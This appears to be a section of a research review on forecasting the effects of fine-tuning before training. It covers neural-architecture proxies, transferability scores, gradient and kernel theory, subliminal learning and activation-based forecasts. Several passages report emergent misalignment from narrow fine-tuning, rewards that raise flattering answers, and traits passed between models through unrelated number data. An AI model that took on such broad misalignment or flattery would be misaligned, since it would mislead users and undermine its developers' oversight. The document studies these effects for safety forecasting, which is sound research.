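Engineers and machine-learning researchers have long tried to replace slow runs with quick calculations. Most of the work in this section is historical, concerns networks much smaller than today's language models, and predicts how well a network will perform rather than which dispositions it will have. But researchers have checked these scores against thousands of trained networks, far more than any fine-tuning study has used, and results since 2025 show that the scores' main weaknesses remain.

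### Surrogate models in engineering design

Simulating an aircraft wing can take hours, so an engineer can't simulate every possible shape. Pandita and Bilionis (2016), in *Extending Expected Improvement for High-dimensional Stochastic Optimization of Expensive Black-Box Functions*, describe the usual remedy, in which the engineer runs a few simulations, fits a surrogate model to the results, uses it to choose the most useful next simulation, refits, and repeats.

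The surrogate is often a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar designs give similar results. For each untested design x it gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation s. The standard deviation is small near designs that the engineer has already simulated and grows with distance from them. *Modeling an Augmented Lagrangian for Blackbox Constrained Optimization* (2014) credits Jones and colleagues, in 1998, with combining the two numbers into a rule for choosing the next run. If the aim is low drag and the lowest value so far is f_min, the rule picks the design with the largest expected improvement:

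EI(x) = (f_min − μ)Φ(z) + sφ(z), where z = (f_min − μ)/s

Here Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the lowest drag so far is 10. Design A has a predicted drag of 9.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its expected improvement is 0.20. Design B has a worse predicted drag, 10.5, but a standard deviation of 2, so its expected improvement is 0.57. The engineer should simulate B, because its drag is uncertain enough that it could be well below 10.

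The new simulation also corrects the surrogate, which is important because an optimizer tends to find the places where a surrogate is wrong. Suppose the surrogate's value for each design is the true value plus a random error. The design with the highest surrogate value probably has both a high true value and an error in its favor. If 1,000 designs are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the top one will look about 3.2 standard deviations better than it is. With 10,000 designs, this rises to about 3.9, so a wider search makes the problem worse. If the true values also vary and are normally distributed, error accounts on average for 1 − r² of the winner's apparent advantage, where r is the correlation between the surrogate and true values. When r = 0.7, error accounts for about half of the advantage.

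A developer who screens hundreds of datasets and trains on the one with the lowest forecast of harm would face the same problem, because the chosen dataset is likely to be one whose harm the forecast underestimates. Testing the model after training would reveal the error, and the developer could use the result to improve the forecast. Even with such corrections, feedback between the fitted surface and the search can slow the search or trap it near a local optimum, as *Modeling an Augmented Lagrangian* warns.

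### Zero-cost proxies

In neural architecture search, a program searches thousands of possible network designs, called architectures, for the one that will be most accurate after training. Training every candidate would take far too much computation. A zero-cost proxy is a score that the program computes from an untrained network in a few seconds and uses in place of the trained accuracy.

Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, adapted several such scores from methods for pruning, which means deleting unimportant weights. To compute the score called snip, a program gives the network random weights, feeds it one batch of training examples, and calculates the loss L and its gradient. It then adds up, over all weights θᵢ,

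snip = Σ |θᵢ · ∂L/∂θᵢ|

One score adds up a term for each weight, which estimates how much setting that weight to zero would change the loss. The term is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, so a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 contributes 0.1. Another score, synflow, replaces the loss with a product of the network's weights, so it needs no data. A third, jacob_cov, measures how differently the network responds to different inputs.

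Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the scores on NAS-Bench-201, a collection of 15,625 small image networks whose trained accuracies are known. They compared each score's ranking of the networks with the ranking by accuracy, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, snip reached 0.58, jacob_cov 0.73 and synflow 0.74. A majority vote among the three reached 0.82. An older method that trains each network briefly in a reduced form reached 0.61, although its inventors had reported 0.87 on a set of 50 networks.

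The new scores also did worse on other sets of networks. Synflow's correlation was 0.37 on a larger collection, NAS-Bench-101. Jacob_cov's was −0.38 on speech-recognition networks, where choosing the network with the lowest score would have worked better than choosing the one with the highest.

*Evaluating Efficient Performance Estimators of Neural Architectures* (Ning, Tang and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores with two trivial baselines, the number of parameters (weights) in the network and the number of arithmetic operations it needs to process an input. None of the scores adapted from pruning ranked networks better than these counts. Most scores also gave similar rankings when the researchers fed the networks random noise instead of images, so they contained little information about the task.

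Ning and colleagues then looked at the highest-scoring networks and found the same problem that surrogates have. Snip and two related scores were too high for networks without skip connections, the shortcuts that carry a signal past a layer. Gradients in such networks can grow enormously from layer to layer, which inflates any score that adds up gradients. These networks are far from the best after training. Synflow scores were excessively high for large networks.

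*A Deeper Look at Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) reports a test of six scores and the two counts on 12 tasks. Their average ranks differed little, from 4.0 out of eight for operation count, the best, to 5.5 for the worst. A random choice would average 4.5. The table shows the Spearman correlations for one set of architectures on three datasets. The spherical version of CIFAR-100 projects the images onto a hemisphere, and the synthetic dataset is random noise labeled by random networks.

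| Score | CIFAR-100 | Spherical CIFAR-100 | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| synflow | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| jacob_cov | 0.72 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| snip | 0.68 | 0.01 | −0.32 |
| Parameter count | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Operation count | 0.71 | 0.02 | −0.07 |

The counts also failed on the two unfamiliar datasets, so a score could have beaten them there and still not been useful. Zero-cost proxies have helped more as one input among several. According to the same article, adding jacob_cov to a predictor fitted to already trained networks improved the predictor by up to 20%.

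### Zero-cost proxies since 2025

Newer scores are much better on the original benchmark. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA-NAS*, compared 19 earlier methods under one protocol. On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-10, the best of them, MeCo, reached 0.915, while parameter count reached 0.753. Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score robustly beats the counts both when networks differ in structure and when they differ in size. Their results for MeCo are slightly better than this suggests, since it also beat parameter count, by about 0.89 to 0.82, on a collection where only layer widths vary. But every earlier method did badly on at least one of their four collections. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search with Weighted Response Correlation* (2025), which proposes new scores, also says that none wins in all situations.

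Yang and colleagues got more consistent results by adding a little training. Combining five scores that take little computation gave a correlation of only 0.747 on the collection of varying widths. They then trained about 6.4% of the networks for about 15% of the usual time, which took 1% of the computation needed to train them all, and used the early accuracy curves to correct the ranking. The correlation rose to 0.894. As a check, they shuffled the curves among the networks in another collection. The correlation fell from 0.516 to 0.465, about what the scores achieved alone, so the curves had added information. Short trial runs may be less helpful for predicting dispositions, since misalignment did not appear early in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

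*ZeroLM* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for language models on 500 small transformer architectures. Parameter count reached a correlation of 0.652, and only three of 16 earlier scores beat it when computed on Wikipedia text. One score, LPZero, reached only 0.187 on that text, compared with 0.748 on web text in the paper that introduced it. Some of that drop may come from differences in how the two teams computed the score. *ZeroLM*'s own score reached 0.765 using only the weights, but one of the two ways of setting its main constant uses the benchmark's own results for trained networks.

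Despite these weaknesses, researchers still build searches that rely entirely on such scores. *Bayesian Optimization in Sequence-to-Architecture Latent Space for Zero-Shot NAS* (2026) optimizes a zero-cost proxy and trains only the winning network. Unlike in the engineer's loop, no training result can correct the score during the search.

### Transferability scores

Transferability scores are closer to fine-tuning forecasts because they start from trained models. They estimate which of several pre-trained models will be most accurate after fine-tuning on a given labeled dataset.

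One of the best known is LEEP, the log expected empirical prediction. It asks how well a pre-trained model's existing categories line up with the new labels. Let p(z|xᵢ) be the probability that the model assigns to its old category z for example xᵢ, and let yᵢ be that example's new label. LEEP first estimates P(y|z), how often the new label is y when the old category is z, by adding up the model's probabilities over the n examples:

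P(y|z) = Σ_{i: yᵢ=y} p(z|xᵢ) / Σᵢ p(z|xᵢ)

It then uses these to predict each new label and averages the log-probabilities of the correct ones:

LEEP = (1/n) Σᵢ log Σ_z P(yᵢ|z) p(z|xᵢ)

Suppose a model trained only to label pictures "dog" or "cat" will be fine-tuned to tell wolves from lynxes, with equal numbers of each. If it gives every wolf an 80% chance of being a dog and every lynx an 80% chance of being a cat, then P(wolf|dog) is 0.8 and P(wolf|cat) is 0.2. The predicted probability of the correct label is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and LEEP is log 0.68 ≈ −0.39. A model that gave "dog" and "cat" 50% each for every picture would score −0.69, and a perfect match between old and new labels would score 0. Another score, LogME, measures how well a simple linear model could explain the new labels from the pre-trained model's activations.

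Published comparisons disagreed about which score was best. Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* by building 715,000 versions of the comparison from the results of only about 440 pairings of a model with a dataset. They varied the pool of models, the target dataset and the measure of success. For choosing a pre-training dataset for labeling the pixels of an image, LogME was best in 56% of comparisons and NLEEP, a variant of LEEP, in 4%. For choosing an architecture for classifying images, NLEEP was best in 73% and LogME in 17%. In the pixel-labeling comparisons, when only the target dataset changed, the average rank correlation between the old and new orderings of the scores was 0.23.

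A third test measured how well the scores predicted which of 100 target datasets a given model would learn best. The best score, GBC, measures how much the classes overlap in the model's activations. Its weighted rank correlation averaged 0.898, but counting the classes in each dataset gave 0.866, because datasets with more classes are harder. When Agostinelli and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of classes, GBC's correlation fell to 0.543. Most of GBC's apparent accuracy could therefore have come from differences in the number of classes.

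Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) found similar instability when they tested seven scores in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*. They drew five random samples of about 27 breast ultrasound images each. LogME ranked a model pre-trained on blood cells first for four samples and last for the fifth. The scores' rankings agreed poorly with the actual ranking after fine-tuning, even when the scores used all the training data.

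The actual ranking was unstable. The blood-cell model came 3rd, 6th or 10th of 12, depending on which ultrasound images the researchers used for fine-tuning. On another dataset every model reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so the ranking depended on tiny differences. A low correlation in such cases may be due more to the unreliable ranking than to a flaw in the score.

### Predicting fine-tuned accuracy from three probing tests

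*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) was an early attempt to use a language model's activations to predict its performance after fine-tuning. A probing test leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small classifier to read a property of a sentence, such as whether its verb is in the past tense, from the activations at one layer. The classifier's accuracy shows how easily it can extract that property.

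*Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* used seven probing tests at each of 12 layers, which gave 84 numbers per model. The researchers also fine-tuned 25 models on six language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. For each task, they fitted a linear formula that predicts fine-tuned accuracy from three of the 84 numbers. The typical error was 40% to 80% smaller than that of a formula fitted to three random numbers. They put the computing time at about two hours for the probing and 30 hours for the fine-tuning.

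The result is promising, but the test was easy in several ways. Only five of the 25 models were originals. The other 20 were copies of those five that the researchers damaged by training them on scrambled text for different lengths of time. Ordinary cross-validation can put copies of the same original in both the training and test sets. The researchers also did not try the amount of damage as a baseline, though it might have predicted much of the loss in accuracy.

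They also searched all 95,284 combinations of three numbers and reported the best one for each task. Cross-validation does not correct for such a search, as Kubinyi's experiments with worm compounds showed, and the researchers apparently did no comparable search for the random baseline. When they repeated the study with a third as many sentences per probing test, the errors were about as small as before, but only two of the 18 selected numbers were the same. Many combinations evidently fit 25 models about equally well, so the selected numbers are weak evidence about which properties make a model easy to fine-tune.

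### Baselines for a fine-tuning forecast

A forecast of fine-tuning must likewise beat trivial baselines on setups that its builders did not use to tune it. The counterparts of parameter count here are the size of the starting model, the learning rate, the number of training steps, and the model's score on the behavior before training. Size alone could predict well, since larger models tended to become more misaligned in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. A measurement of activations that merely tracks size would seem to predict misalignment across those models, but it would add nothing to a prediction based on size.

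A second baseline is the average shift that each dataset caused in other models. A forecast that does no better than this baseline may recognize harmful datasets, but it cannot tell which models they will affect. Researchers can also replace the training data with unrelated text and compute the forecast again, as Ning and colleagues did with random noise. If the forecast barely changes, it depends little on the content of the training data. The same checks apply to current predictors fitted to hundreds of language-model runs, where the builders have many more settings to choose from.

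## Theory: what the starting model determines about the trained one

Researchers kept most of the scores in the previous section because they correlated with performance after training, but part of a fine-tuning forecast can be derived from the training rule. Anyone with the starting model's weights and a training example can calculate how the first small training step will change the probability of any other response. Much of the theory is about extending this calculation to longer runs and when that extension fails.

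### One gradient step

Suppose a developer trains a model on an example u, which is a prompt with a response, and wants to know how this affects another response o, such as a flattering answer to a different prompt. Let log π(u) and log π(o) be the log-probabilities of the two responses given their prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on u minimizes −log π(u), so one step of gradient descent gives

θ′ = θ + η ∇log π(u)

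When the weights move a little, any smooth function of them changes by approximately its gradient times the movement:

log π′(o) − log π(o) ≈ ∇log π(o) · (θ′ − θ)

Putting the first equation into the second gives the first-order forecast:

log π′(o) − log π(o) ≈ η ∇log π(o) · ∇log π(u)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results. In a toy model with three weights, let the gradient for u be (0.4, −0.3, 0) and the gradient for o be (0.2, −0.5, 0.1). Their inner product is 0.23. With a learning rate of 0.1, the log-probability of o rises by 0.023, which would raise a probability of 2% to about 2.05%. A negative inner product would mean training on u makes o less likely. The forecast leaves out terms of order η², so halving the learning rate halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter.

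The forecaster averages the gradients of the examples in a batch. To represent a disposition, the forecaster can average the gradients of many responses that show it and subtract the average gradient of responses that don't.

### How learning one answer changes the others

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this one-step effect into three factors:

change in log-probabilities for o ≈ −η A K G

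G is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training target, and it shrinks as the model learns the example. K holds inner products of gradients and measures how similar u and o are for the model. A adjusts the result so that the probabilities for o still add up to 1. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates K with a network that reads handwritten digits. One training step on a picture of a 4 raised the probability of the answer "4" for a picture of a 9, but hardly changed the predictions for a 0.

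Ren and Sutherland then fine-tuned open language models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples and tracked 14 kinds of response to 500 of the prompts. The training answers became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions of them first became more likely and later less likely, and scrambled versions became less likely throughout. Ren attributes this to two effects: learning an answer raises the probability of similar answers, and because probabilities must sum to one, it lowers the probability of everything else. Once the model has nearly learned the training answer, G is small and the first effect fades. A forecast from the first step would therefore have the right sign for a rephrased answer early in the run but could have the wrong one at the end.

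Answers to other training questions kept gaining probability, even though they did not fit the prompt. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason fine-tuned models hallucinate.

The analysis works best when K changes little, or at least when the most similar pairs of examples stay the most similar. In the digit network, K's values changed a lot during training, but their ranking was fairly stable after a messy early phase. G changes much more, but predictably, because its formula is simple.

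Preference training adds a step in the other direction, since it also lowers the probability of rejected responses. Ren and Sutherland found that this can have an odd result, which they named the squeezing effect. Suppose a model can give four responses to a prompt, and training pushes down the least likely one. In a simplified model where only the last layer learns, the update raises the score of each other response in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely response gains the most. With a step of size 1, the probabilities change as follows:

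| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 80% | 89% |
| Second | 15% | 8.7% |
| Third | 4% | 2.1% |
| Rejected | 1% | 0.2% |

The second and third responses lost about half their probability even though they were not in the training data. Ren and Sutherland use this effect to explain why long DPO runs can make even the preferred responses less likely. The effect also matters for forecasting because the response that gains the most probability may not be in the preference pairs, so a forecaster would have to sample from the starting model to find it.

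### When the starting gradients describe a whole run

The simplest way to forecast many steps is to assume that the gradients stay as they were at the start. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested when this is reasonable. They say that a run shows kernel behavior if it meets two conditions. The first-order formula must describe the change in the outputs well, and the gradient for each input must stay close to its initial value. The kernel is the table of inner products

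K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

where f is the model's output and θ₀ the starting weights. If both conditions hold, training the network is equivalent to fitting a much simpler model, kernel regression, which needs only this table and the training labels. The forecaster could then calculate the end of the run from the starting model.

The formula needs a change for Adam, the optimizer most developers use, because Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight. Early in training with a small learning rate, it moves every weight up or down by roughly the same amount. Malladi and colleagues therefore replace the training example's gradient with its signs. In the toy model above, (0.4, −0.3, 0) becomes (1, −1, 0) and the inner product rises from 0.23 to 0.7, so a forecast that ignores the optimizer can be very inaccurate.

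Malladi and colleagues also proved that very wide networks show kernel behavior if the pre-trained model can already nearly solve the task. They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. The kernel matched fine-tuning reasonably well on 12 of the 14 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behavior on eight of the 14.

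The failures fit the theory fairly well. On movie-review sentiment, with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent, the kernel reached 89.2% accuracy and fine-tuning 89.7%. On sorting questions by type, the kernel reached 77.8% and fine-tuning 93.2%. The prompt for the second task was just a colon, which contained little information about the task, so the model had to change more during training. On news classification, the kernel could solve the task, but the approximation failed because the best Adam runs used too high a learning rate.

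These eight successes are weaker evidence for forecasting than they seem. A task passed if the first-order formula recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, a threshold Malladi and colleagues chose by hand. They also measured accuracy on short tasks, not dispositions. Emergent misalignment may be a hard case for the kernel view, because an assistant that almost never gives malicious answers has to change a great deal before it gives them often.

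The kernel view gives a reason to expect similar results from LoRA and full fine-tuning in some runs. One of LoRA's two thin matrices starts random and the other starts at zero, so the first gradient is a random projection of the full one. Random projections roughly preserve inner products if the rank is high enough. But the proof covers only plain gradient descent in runs that already show kernel behavior.

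### Influence functions and linear response

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted for slightly more. Assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss, and let H be the matrix of the loss's second derivatives there. Giving example u a little extra weight ε moves the minimum by ε H⁻¹∇log π(u), so that

change in log π(o) ≈ ε ∇log π(o) · H⁻¹∇log π(u)

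This is the one-step forecast with the learning rate replaced by εH⁻¹. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lets the weights move further in directions where the loss is flatter. If the loss curves 100 times as sharply in one direction as in another, the same gradient moves the minimum only a hundredth as far in the sharper direction.

The formula can be accurate for simple models whose loss has a single minimum, but neural networks don't meet its assumptions. Developers often stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Many different settings of the weights also produce the same outputs, so H usually has no inverse. Researchers add a constant to H's diagonal to make it invertible, but the answer then depends on the constant. Influence functions also require a finished training run, so they can help forecast the effect of a small change to that run's data, but not the result of a first run on a new dataset.

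Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, avoid the single minimum by averaging over many weight settings that fit the data. They write μ for the averages of some measurements of the model's internal structure and h for the mixture of training data. For a very small change in the mixture,

dμ = χ dh

This is called linear response in physics, where χ might describe how much a material's magnetization changes in a weak magnetic field. To estimate an entry of χ, a program samples weights near a trained model and records a measurement and the loss on one example. The entry is minus the covariance of the measurement and the loss, up to a constant. If the measurement tends to be high where the loss is low, training on more such examples should raise the measurement. Inverting the equation gives the change in data that should produce a desired change in the model.

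Wang and Murfet tested this by retraining small models. In a language model with 3 million parameters, they first studied a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Removing the relevant tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times the usual weight made it form sooner.

Their second test used models that judge whether a string of parentheses is properly nested. The training data also fit a simpler rule, which only checks that there are as many opening as closing parentheses. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", and 100 models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on these strings. When Wang and Murfet added examples meant to make the nesting rule harder to learn, all 100 new models learned the counting rule and averaged 0.4%. When they instead added examples meant to make the counting rule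 harder to learn, the average rose to 49.7%.

The models changed in the intended direction both times, but the explanation was right only once. In the second case, the added examples made the nesting rule simpler by Wang and Murfet's measure, instead of making the counting rule more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in data was too large for a linear formula. The tests also involved training from scratch, and the measurements came from models that had already learned the circuit or one of the rules. A forecast for fine-tuning would have to be made without such models.

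### Why the same data can affect two models differently

Subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated data, has a partial explanation in the same first-order theory. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, proved a result about a student that starts with the same weights as its teacher, θ₀. Suppose the teacher takes one small gradient step that strengthens a trait, which moves its weights by δ. The student then takes one step to imitate the teacher's outputs on some inputs x. It reduces

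½ ‖f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀ + δ)‖²

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, so the student's step is ηJᵀJδ. The inner product of this step with the teacher's movement is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

To first order, the student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever the teacher's outputs on x reflect any of its change. Because δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait, the student's step strengthens it too. The proof holds for any x, including lists of numbers. If the student starts with different weights from the teacher's, its own derivatives replace one of the two J's, and the inner product can have either sign. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model.

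So reading the data isn't always enough to predict what fine-tuning will do. If the same list of numbers makes one model favor owls and leaves another unchanged, a forecast based only on the list would be the same for both models and must be wrong for one of them.

The theorem also covers only one step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the student may stop following the teacher once the teacher has moved far from their shared starting point. Moving the teacher further makes it easier to tell apart from the starting model, but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) adds that the student's gradients need not stay aligned with the trait as its weights change. The size of the effect also depends on how many outputs the student imitates. According to *Why Ghost Outputs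 Teach* (2026), the alignment weakens when there are far fewer of these outputs than units in the network's last hidden layer.

Experiments on language models fit the theorem less well than its wide use as an explanation suggests. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning did not transfer the trait in any of them. Plain gradient descent also failed to transfer it, despite reaching a similarly low loss, while LoRA with Adam transferred it reliably. These results don't contradict the theorem, which is about plain gradient descent and applies to full fine-tuning. It guarantees only that the first step does not weaken the trait, and the gain may be tiny. But something about LoRA and Adam must make the effect large enough to notice. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues still call the mechanism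 unclear.

The same paper compared the starting model's gradients on numbers from a cat-loving teacher with its gradients on ordinary numbers. The difference pointed weakly in the teacher's trait direction. A forecaster who knows which trait to look for may therefore be able to detect it by measuring the starting model, even if no reader could find it in the text.

### Reward-based training as a reweighting of the starting model

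For training with a reward, a different calculation skips the individual steps and gives the best possible end point. As described in the first section, the usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model π₀. For a single prompt, this is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all responses y. Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

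with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, π₀ cancels and what remains is

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to the starting policy times exp(reward/β). *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) calls this an exponential tilt of the starting model.

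For example, suppose every flattering answer earns a reward higher by *a* than every other answer. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(*a*/β). With *a* = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the factor is e³ ≈ 20. A behavior that starts at 2% has odds of 0.0204, which rise to 0.41, or a probability of about 29%. A behavior that starts at 0.01% rises only to about 0.2%. The table shows how much the result depends on β.

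| Starting rate | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.4% | 29% | 89% |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% | 3.9% |

The average advantage is not enough for a forecast if rewards vary. Suppose half of the flattering answers earn 3 more than non-flattering answers and the other half earn nothing extra. The average advantage is still 1.5, but with β = 0.5 the rate of flattering answers rises from 2% to about 80%, because the exponential gives far more weight to the highest-scoring answers. A forecaster would need to sample answers from the starting model and score each one.

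The formula assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real runs may not do. A rare behavior may hardly appear in the samples the model learns from. If a run draws eight answers to each of 10,000 prompts, a behavior found in 2% of answers appears about 1,600 times, and one found in 0.01% appears about eight times. Bhalla and colleagues write that if a behavior is too rare at the start, preference training or RL almost certainly cannot teach it without harming the model's other abilities.

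The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the reward and β, and that the run penalizes KL divergence. DPO has the same optimum in theory, but its data includes ratings for only a few responses per prompt. The squeezing effect can move probability to a response that nobody rated, and the formula can't predict this without a reward for that response.

The formula also treats each prompt separately, which is a more serious limitation for forecasting dispositions. It gives the best distribution of answers for the prompts in training but does not determine what happens on others. Rewarding bad health advice can make a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. Predicting this requires an account of how a change on one prompt spreads to another, which gradient inner products provide.

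Bhalla and colleagues apply the formula to a reward that is the sum of separate parts for concepts such as helpfulness and formality. Each part then adds its own term to the log-probabilities. This is the basis for testing preference data for unwanted concepts before training.

### Why training may favor broad misalignment

A model trained on bad financial advice often becomes broadly misaligned, though it could learn to give bad advice only about finance. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that the broad solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, judging by its efficiency and stability. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change in the weights lowers the training loss a lot, and stable if small disturbances to the weights do little damage.

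A toy model shows how the starting weights could produce this preference. Suppose fine-tuning on bad financial advice can adjust two weights, a broad one that makes bad answers more likely on every subject and a narrow one that makes them more likely only in finance. If the starting model's financial advice is three times as sensitive to the broad weight, a gradient step moves that weight three times as far. Each unit of movement also has three times the effect, so the broad weight accounts for nine-tenths of the improvement. If the sensitivities were reversed, it would account for only a tenth. Such differences might help explain why fine-tuning on the same insecure code misaligned some models and not others, although nobody has shown that they do.

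Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the broad solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. Runs that learned the training data equally well did not differ meaningfully in alignment, and in most of their experiments misalignment increased as the training loss fell. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues' result, but they tested the schedules on only one model and one dataset, and other changes to training could still lead to a narrower solution.

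Springer and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach to prediction. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, they used the overlap between fine-tuning directions and alignment-sensitive directions to predict alignment scores. First-order theory suggests why this could work. If g is the gradient of an alignment score and the run moves the weights by Δθ, the score changes by about

g · Δθ = ‖g‖ ‖Δθ‖ cos φ

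where φ is the angle between the two directions. A run that moves the weights a long way can leave alignment intact if it moves them at right angles to g, and a short run can do damage if it moves them straight against g. But a forecast must estimate the direction of Δθ before the run, and g may change on the way.

### What first-order theory leaves out

The next term in the approximation is ½ Δθ · HΔθ, where H now holds the second derivatives of the quantity being forecast. This curvature term grows with the square of the total distance the weights move. Using a smaller learning rate with proportionally more steps makes each step more accurate but does little to improve a forecast made entirely from the starting gradients.

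The reward formula shows how large the error can be. In the earlier example, a behavior at 2% with an advantage of 1.5 initially rises by 2.94 percentage points per unit of 1/β. Extending that straight line to β = 0.5 gives 7.9%, but the exact answer is 29%. A straight line works much better for log-odds, which rise by exactly a/β. A forecaster should therefore predict changes in log-odds or log-probabilities and then convert them into rates.

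This may matter for emergent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein could not detect a fifth of the way through their runs. A hundredfold rise in misaligned answers, from 0.001% to 0.1%, would not show up in a test with a few hundred answers. Log-probabilities of preselected misaligned answers might show the change earlier, but over a long training run the gradients may also have changed too much for the rest to be predictable from the starting model.

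First-order theory also ignores the order of the training examples. Let g₁ and g₂ be the loss gradients of two examples and H₁ and H₂ their matrices of second derivatives, all at the starting weights. Training on the first example and then the second leads to different weights than the reverse order, and the difference is about

η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

This is tiny for one pair, but a run has thousands of steps, and an early difference can change every gradient that follows. The same applies to developers who train in several stages.

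Random seeds determine the order of the data and, in LoRA, the initial values of one of the thin matrices. If two solutions fit the data about equally well, these small differences can determine which one the model learns. Wang and Murfet's 100 models on the original parentheses data differed only in seed and example order, yet most learned the counting rule and some learned the nesting rule. Fine-tuning runs should vary less because they share a starting model, whereas these networks began from random weights. Even so, the seed determined whether some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned. In such cases, a forecaster can only give the probability of each outcome.

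## Experiments that forecast supervised fine-tuning from activations

Activations take less computation than gradients, so several research groups have tried to forecast the effects of supervised fine-tuning from activations alone. The effects they predict range from a preference for pandas to a drop in exam scores. The next section covers activation methods for preference data, and the discussion of the forecasting benchmark covers a probe that needs only a base model's text.

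### Adding the training data's average activation

The simplest method comes from Wang and colleagues. A program runs the starting model over n training examples, records the activation hᵢ at the last token of each one, and averages them:

h̄ = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

While the starting model answers a test question, the program adds a multiple of this average to the model's activations a:

a′ = a + αh̄

The method averages the activations that the training data produces at each layer, then adds each average to the model's activations at that layer. The researchers ask for the model's favorite animal, leader or place in several wordings and sample ten answers to each. The forecast is the share of answers that name the panda, Ronald Reagan or whatever else the data might promote. The method assumes that training pushes the model's activations toward those the data already produces, so that adding the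 average imitates training.

The developer has to name the behavior in advance, because the average doesn't show what will change. A developer who never asked about politicians would not find out that a dataset promotes Reagan. But the developer can reuse the same averages for any number of questions, so checking a long fixed list is practical.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on subliminal-learning datasets, each written by a model told to love a particular target. The table shows how often three starting models named the target.

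| Model and target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, New York | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, panda | 1.6% | 23.2% | 63.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, New York | 15.2% | 38.6% | 17.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, panda | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
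| Gemma 3 12B, New York | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

The first two forecasts were close. Over all eight cases, though, the average error was 28 percentage points, compared with 31 for forecasting no change. The method predicted the right direction in six cases, but every dataset was built to promote its target, and always guessing a rise would have been right in seven. For Qwen2.5-32B, the method forecast rises of 22 and 23 points, while the actual rises were 62 and 2.

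The choice of α explains some of these errors. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and kept the best result, which their appendix describes as the largest value at which the model still wrote coherently. This rule favors forecasts of a rise but limits their size. With the Reagan data, α = 2 raised the rate to about 20%, and at α = 3 the model began to write nonsense, so the method could not reach 98%.

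In the New York case, Wang and colleagues found the bias in the activations using the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to an earlier layer to see which words are most probable there. In Qwen3-14B, "New York City" was more probable on the biased data than on ordinary data. Yet training on the biased data lowered the share of answers that named New York, to 3.4%. Training on the ordinary data lowered it further, to 0.8%, so something the two datasets shared must have outweighed the bias. The biased data did raise the share relative to the ordinary data, which is another reason to measure a shift against a control run.

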